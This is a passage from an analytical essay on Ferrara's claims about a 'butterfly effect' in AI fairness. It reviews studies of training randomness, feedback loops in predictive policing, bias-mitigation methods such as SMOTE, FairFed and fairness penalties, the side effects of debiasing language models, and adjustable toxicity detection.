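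The two papers disagree about causes. Jordan found that after long training, varying the initial weights alone produced as much variation as varying everything, while Ganesh and colleagues found that initial weights hardly mattered. Their training schedules may explain the difference. Jordan gradually cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to zero, so the final batches could barely change the network. Ganesh and colleagues describe a single learning rate, and in their networks the final batches mattered most. This would be easy to test by repeating the census experiment with a rate that falls to zero.

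### When a nudge matters

Later work has looked more closely at the sensitivity that Jordan saw. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained an image network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and changed the copy slightly. They then trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness matched, so that any further divergence had to come from the nudge. They compared the final networks in four ways:

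- The distance between the two sets of weights.
- The loss barrier, meaning how far the training error rises for networks that lie on a straight line between the two sets of weights. A high barrier indicates that they have reached separate solutions.
- The same barrier after reordering one network's units to match the other's, because two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order.
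- The similarity of the networks' internal representations of the same images.

Changing a single weight at the start sent the two copies to separate solutions, which remained separate even after the units were reordered. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only very large ones, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable, although for some language models a longer first round of training made fine-tuning less stable.

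The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially, so the formula for sensitive dependence, with its constant rate λ, does not describe it. "Butterfly effect" is still a fair name for the early phase. The study supports the idea that networks are unpredictably sensitive, but Kwok and colleagues did not compare outcomes for groups of people, so it does not show whether anyone is treated less fairly as a result.

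Their finding and Ganesh's, where the end of training mattered most, could both hold because the experiments differed. Kwok and colleagues made one small change to the network and then kept everything the same, whereas a different data order keeps affecting the network until the last batch. An early change could determine which solution the network reaches, while the latest batches shift how it treats uncertain cases.

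Networks can also differ in ways that their decisions don't show. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small image classifiers under each of four conditions and compared their confidence. Two models could have similar accuracy, and make decisions about equally close to those of the group average, but differ in how many cases they were unsure about. The researchers did not measure fairness either. But if a lender later moved its cutoff, a model with more borderline cases would reverse more decisions.

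### Fairness across seeds and samples

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on randomness in machine learning, compares models trained on different samples of the COMPAS data on reoffending. The models had similar overall error, but their error rates for subgroups varied widely. The result averaged over many models was close to fair, as the analogy with Lorenz would suggest. The records themselves may still be skewed, which averaging can't fix.

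Resampling is a bigger change than reshuffling, and small datasets make its effects worse. The thesis also covers 1,001,000 models trained on a German credit dataset with about 600 usable records, and the estimates still varied a great deal. A bank with that little data could not learn much about a model's fairness from one training run.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) extends the fairness result to a language model adapted for speech. It compared six versions of the model that differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the spread between versions was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error from a single run. The seed also made more difference than the compression factor, a deliberate design setting, in 23 of 30 combinations of demographic category and performance measure.

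Six runs are too few to show how large the extreme differences can get. Here too, chance changed the size of the gap more than it changed which group fared worst, since Black speakers were the worst-served ethnic group at every compression setting. An auditor could have predicted which group that would be, but would have needed several runs to estimate the size of the gap.

Not every system is this sensitive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a method for correcting an early-warning system's predictions after the system makes them, and repeated the procedure with 20 seeds. For gender and residency, every group measure was the same each time. For age, results varied only for the 778 people whose age was unknown, and their false positive rate moved by at most half a percentage point. This is weaker evidence about training because the procedure mainly tests the correction step.

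The method treats the smallest group in the data as the disadvantaged one, whatever the model does, and this design choice is consequential. In all 20 runs, it changed 706 predictions in the residency test, all for the international group. No seed could alter the direction of those changes, but a developer could have predicted it by reading the rule and counting the groups.

### Feedback loops

A small difference can grow each time a feedback loop repeats, whereas a new seed changes a model only once. Ferrara describes how a policing system trained on past crime records can send more officers to certain neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which then go into the records. The paper cites *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* by Ensign and colleagues (2018) for feedback loops in general. A simple calculation shows that whether such a loop amplifies a small bias depends on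 its rules.

Imagine two districts with the same amount of crime and one patrol a day. The system picks a district at random, with probabilities that match each district's share of recorded incidents so far. The patrol is equally likely to record an incident wherever it goes. Probability theorists call this process a Pólya urn, and its long-run behaviour depends heavily on the starting records:

- With one recorded incident in each district, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely. There is a 50% chance that one of the districts ends up with more than three quarters of them.
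- With 100 incidents in each, the long-run split stays close to even, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.
- With 60 in one and 40 in the other, the expected split remains 60 to 40. The loop preserves the initial bias but does not enlarge it on average.

Now suppose the system always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded incidents. If the records start at 101 and 100, the first district gets every patrol. The second can never catch up, even if it has more crime. A difference of one record has a large effect, and anyone who knows the rule and the records can predict it.

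When there are few records, small differences can unpredictably change the outcome of this kind of loop. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the loop can lock in a tiny lead. If patrols choose districts in proportion to the records but one district yields slightly more incidents per visit, that district's share predictably creeps towards 100%. Real police forces also receive reports from residents, which can correct the records if the system uses them.

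Ferrara also warns of "algorithmic confounding", in which a system's predictions can influence the data used to evaluate it. In the winner-takes-all example, every newly recorded incident comes from the district the system chose. The system's predictions would look correct every time in an evaluation based on those records, even if most of the crime were in the other district.

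## Ferrara's remedies and his case for controlled bias

Fairness researchers usually sort their methods by whether they act before, during or after training. In the survey, Ferrara uses a similar scheme, with stages he calls pre-processing, model selection and post-processing, but he applies it loosely. He lists adversarial debiasing under pre-processing, although it changes how a model trains, and his own Fair Class Balancing under model selection, although it changes the training data.

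### One method for each stage

**Pre-processing.** One form of oversampling, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), takes a record from the rarer class, picks a similar record from the same class, and creates a new record at a random point between the two. If two similar borrowers who defaulted earned $30,000 and $34,000, SMOTE might add a third who earned $31,500. It repeats this until the classes are about the same size.

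**Model selection.** A developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimizes, which then becomes

error + c × (gap between groups).

The developer chooses c. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 12 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 4 points. With c = 0.1 the totals are 11.2 and 11.4, so the first model wins. With c = 0.5 they are 16 and 13, so the second wins.

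**Post-processing.** Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds changes a model's decisions without changing the model. The lender in the earlier example approved 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, but 20% of unqualified applicants in group A and only 10% in group B. If the lender randomly reverses about 3% of its approvals and 11% of its refusals in group B, that group's expected approval rates become 80% and 20%, matching group A's.

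Ferrara names limits for each stage. Pre-processing takes time and may fail if the data is already biased. People disagree about which model counts as fair. Post-processing can be complex and may require a lot more data. The random reversals are more awkward because the lender must know each applicant's group and apply a different rule to each group.

He also warns that making a model fairer may reduce its accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods for reducing bias in image models and in models that handle both images and text. It found that adding varied training examples could improve fairness without reducing accuracy, while penalties like the one above showed pronounced trade-offs between the two. Well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat specialized fairness methods in some comparisons, and no method was best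 on every dataset. So a developer who compares a new fairness method with a carelessly tuned baseline may credit the method with gains that tuning alone would have produced.

### Smaller gaps and lower sensitivity

In the butterfly paper, Ferrara recommends four groups of remedies: better data, algorithmic fairness, monitoring, and robustness against attacks. He writes that they help mitigate the butterfly effect, but he tests none of them. They serve different purposes, and only some address sensitivity to small changes.

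The clearest example is the condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed for individual fairness:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, M(x) gives the probability of each decision for person x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. For a loan, D can be the difference in the chance of approval. If d is 0.05 for two applicants, their chances of approval can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

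A lender that approves everyone who scores 600 or more breaks this condition, because one point can change the chance of approval from 0 to 100%. The lender could comply by raising the chance steadily from 0 at a score of 550 to 100% at 650, so that one point changes it by only one percentage point, but luck would then decide the outcome for everyone in between.

Randomized smoothing, one of the robustness methods on Ferrara's list, also limits sensitivity. It adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer, and it can guarantee that no alteration below a certain size will change that answer. This matters for fairness because, as Ferrara reports, Nanda and colleagues found that small adversarial changes fool networks more easily for some race and gender subgroups than for others.

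But both guarantees cover only changes to an input, with the model held fixed. Many of the changes that worry Ferrara are to the training data or the design, and these produce a new model. Two models can each satisfy Dwork's condition and still give the same applicant very different chances. If a hospital's d counts patients as similar when their expected costs are similar, a program that ranks patients by cost can also satisfy the condition, however badly it treats Black patients.

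Oversampling, fairness penalties and output adjustment mostly aim to reduce an average gap between groups. That is often more useful than reducing sensitivity to small changes, but a model with a small average gap can still be highly sensitive. Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness still varied between runs under three such methods. Reversing decisions at random also makes outcomes less predictable, since two identical applicants in group B can now get different answers. To show that a remedy reduces the butterfly effect, a researcher would have to make the same small change many times, with and without the remedy, and compare how much the group gap moves.

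### Fair Class Balancing

The butterfly paper recommends SMOTE, a standard balancing technique, as a way to improve fairness. It does not mention that Yan, Kao and Ferrara (2020), in *Fair class balancing*, had shown that common balancing techniques can increase unfairness on real data.

Part of the trouble is that "minority class" in SMOTE means the rarer *outcome*, which need not have anything to do with a minority group of people. Suppose a dataset has 500 people in each of two groups, and 150 people in group A but only 50 in group B have the favourable outcome. A developer who balances the outcomes copies each favourable record until there are four of it:

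| | Favourable share, group A | Favourable share, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 20 points |
| After balancing outcomes overall | 600 of 950 (63%) | 200 of 650 (31%) | 32 points |
| After balancing outcomes within each group | 350 of 700 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 0 points |

Balancing within each group removes the gap in the training data, but it requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organizations lack that information. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) describes Fair Class Balancing as a method that replaces the protected attribute with proxies discovered in the data. It clusters similar records and uses the clusters as stand-ins for groups when it balances outcomes. Yan and colleagues report that this improved fairness while keeping predictions accurate.

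The method should work best where the clusters match the protected groups. If each cluster contains a similar mix of both groups, balancing within clusters does little more than balancing overall. An organization that doesn't record the protected attribute can't check how closely its clusters match the groups.

Later work confirms that balancing can help on one measure and hurt on another. *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025) adapts oversampling to streaming data. The method beat other fairness-aware stream methods on balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across outcomes) but showed significant discrimination when judged by equalized odds or individual fairness.

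### FairFed

Hospitals that want to train a model together may be unable to share patient records. In federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The usual method, FedAvg, gives each participant influence in proportion to its number of records. If a large hospital's data is skewed, the shared model can inherit the skew.

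Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, a paper that Ferrara co-authored, change the averaging. The team was due to present it at the AAAI conference in February 2023, according to Cohen, in *Training Algorithms To Make Fair Decisions Using Private Data*. Each round has four steps:

1. Each participant corrects for bias on its own data, by any method it likes, and updates the model.
2. The server computes the overall fairness gap F, using encryption-style techniques that reveal only totals.
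3. Each participant k compares F with the gap F_k on its own data. The difference is Δ_k = |F − F_k|.
4. The participant's influence ω_k changes to ω_k − β(Δ_k − average Δ), and the server rescales the results to add up to 1 and averages the models.

The setting β controls how strongly fairness affects the averaging. At zero, the method is the same as FedAvg.

Suppose three hospitals start with equal influence, β is 1, the overall gap is −0.10, and the local gaps are −0.11, −0.07 and 0. (The overall gap need not be the average of the local ones, because the hospitals have different mixes of patients.) The new shares of influence are about 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28. The hospital where the model shows no gap loses influence because FairFed favours participants whose gap is close to the overall gap, and relies on their own corrections to make the shared model fairer.

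Ezzeldin and colleagues tested it on income records (Adult) and on the COMPAS data. The gap below is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the other group's, in percentage points, when the groups were spread very unevenly across participants. FedFB is a competing federated method, and FairRep transforms the data to remove bias.

| Method | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
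|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −17.4 | 83.5% | −6.5 | 67.4% |
| Best local correction, without FairFed | +5.2 | 83.1% | −5.5 | 66.6% |
| FedFB | −1.9 | 82.5% | −6.2 | 67.4% |
| FairFed with reweighted data | −1.7 | 83.0% | −5.7 | 67.2% |
| FairFed with FairRep | +2.3 | 82.4% | +3.7 | 66.1% |

FairFed clearly beats FedAvg on the income data, but it barely beats FedFB. Its advantage over FedFB is mainly privacy, because FedFB requires participants to share how the model performs on each group. When the groups were spread evenly, FairFed usually added little to local correction. These figures are averages over 20 random seeds, so they don't show how much the gap varied between runs.

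In a more realistic test, Ezzeldin and colleagues treated the 50 states and Puerto Rico as participants, and the racial gap in income predictions shrank only from 6.2 to 5.0 points. In a test on hospital workers' stress, the gender gap fell from 19.9 points to 0.4, but accuracy was only 55.6%, and always answering "not stressed" would have been right for about 53% of the records. A model that barely improves on giving everyone the same answer can have a small gap without being much use to either group.

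FairFed's rule is a heuristic with experimental support. Of the later methods, *FedFACT* (2025) offers a framework for controlling group fairness with provable guarantees, and *pFedFair* (2025) seeks the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy when participants' data differ.

### Why Ferrara wants to keep some bias

In July 2023, Ferrara wrote in The Conversation that he had asked ChatGPT for a joke about Sicilians and got one implying that they are stinky. Ferrara, who grew up in Sicily, was disgusted. But he argues that deleting such jokes from the training data could do unforeseen damage, because nobody knows what else the model would learn from the change. He concludes that developers should let generative AI be biased "in a carefully controlled way", with fairness as the goal.

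In *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, Ferrara (2023) argues more fully that some bias is inevitable. Language carries its users' assumptions, which are hard to separate from useful patterns. Norms differ between communities, people disagree about what is fair, and all of this keeps changing. He adds that a biased model can still be useful if its users understand its limits, and that it may even reveal inequalities that society should address.

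These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can build a model with no bias, but they don't show how much bias to accept. The argument also depends on a different meaning of "bias" from the one in his survey, where bias leads to unfair outcomes by definition and fairness is the absence of bias. On those definitions, keeping some bias could not serve fairness. The argument makes more sense if "bias" includes any built-in preference, and the article does include some harmless ones, such as a company's choice to favour formal writing over creative writing.

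Ferrara posted the first version of *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* in April 2023, three months before the butterfly paper. In the November version, under the heading "Non-linearity", he briefly makes the butterfly claim, writing that small biases may have "massive negative effects" and that large ones may do little harm. He suggests that randomized controlled trials could establish how the size of a bias relates to its effects, but treats ethics as an obstacle. That objection applies to experiments on real applicants or patients, but researchers could answer much of the question without them by retraining a model a thousand times and measuring its decisions on stored records.

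### Side effects of debiasing

In The Conversation, Ferrara writes that small variations in training data or configuration can change a system's results significantly, and that these changes are "impossible to predict in advance". Taken literally, this undermines his own remedies, because oversampling changes the training data and a fairness penalty changes the configuration. If no one can predict the effects of such changes, there is no reason to expect the remedies to help and no way to control bias with them.

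A weaker version is more plausible: developers can often predict the average effect of a remedy, but not all of its side effects. Ferrara later helped to test this. Chand and colleagues applied four debiasing techniques to ten language models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters:

- Logit Steering finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it at one layer.
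- Activation Patching does the same at the last five layers.
- Prompt Debiasing tells the model to avoid stereotypes.
- BiasEdit trains small networks to alter the model's weights.

Each experiment targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, and then measured all four. The test, StereoSet, offers a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations, which are a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these to the irrelevant sentence. The researchers combine them as

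ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets an overall score of 72. If debiasing brings SS to a perfect 50 but LMS falls to 70, the overall score drops to 70, even though the model is less stereotyped.

The combined score for the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. In the untargeted categories, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score most often, in 72.5% of runs, though training on StereoSet examples gave it an advantage. Logit Steering reduced the score in only 35% of runs.

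This is good evidence that side effects are common and that a developer who checks only the targeted category will miss them. It is weaker evidence for a butterfly effect, because removing a direction from five layers is not obviously a small change, and the average losses the researchers highlight are only about two to three points. Some of the loss is in coherence, not fairness. The largest changes were in religion, which had only 78 test items, so its stereotype score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The statement that "every debiasing intervention comes with trade-offs" is also too strong, since more than two thirds of the tests on untargeted categories found no significant worsening.

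Some side effects are predictable. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that training models to avoid toxic language made them worse at handling African-American English and mentions of minority identities. This happened because toxicity datasets wrongly associate such language with abuse. A developer who checked the data for that association could have anticipated the harm.

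### What monitoring can catch

To deal with unpredictability, Ferrara recommends constant monitoring, which can reveal gaps that nobody foresaw. Monitoring works well when the groups are large, the organization records who belongs to them, and reliable data on outcomes arrives quickly. Developers who test each new version before release can also catch some problems before anyone is harmed.

It works less well for small groups. If a new version of a system wrongly flags 12% of one group's harmless posts instead of 10%, the change would be hard to notice in 200 posts but obvious in 10,000.

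More data does not help if the monitor measures the wrong thing. In the health program Obermeyer studied, a dashboard tracking the accuracy of cost predictions would have shown no problem. Algorithmic confounding, where predictions shape the records used to check them, can also hide a bias. Monitoring a single model can't show which people would have received a different decision from another, equally good model.

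### Who sets the tolerance

As an example of controlled bias, Ferrara says in The Conversation that he and his collaborators developed a toxicity detector that lets users specify how much bias to tolerate. He says it accounts for the norms of the group in which someone is writing and treats African-American English and posts by LGBTQ+ people much more fairly than traditional detectors do. The article doesn't explain how the detector works or give its error rates.

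The problem it addresses is real, as research reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) shows. In one study, models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive as other tweets. In another, a widely used service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

A single sensitivity slider would not fix this. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that one toxicity model wrongly flagged African-American English more often than standard American English at every cutoff, so moving the cutoff would change the number of wrong flags without removing the gap. Users would need a separate control for the gap. In *Finding Pareto Trade-offs in Fair and Accurate Detection of Toxic Speech* (2022), three ordinary classifiers were about 6 points less accurate on African-American English. The paper's method could inform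 such a control. It traces the available combinations of overall accuracy and balance between dialects, but someone still has to choose one.

It matters whether that person also bears the consequences. *Recourse for Reclamation* (2024) let 30 people adjust the toxicity filter on a language model's output, and they found the adjustable filter more usable than a fixed one. These people saw the results of their own settings. On a social network, though, a platform's setting can silence a writer who had no say in it, and a loan applicant doesn't choose how much bias the lender tolerates.

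Giving the choice to users could also bring back the original bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Ferrara calls for collaboration among developers, users and affected communities but does not say whose view should prevail when they disagree.
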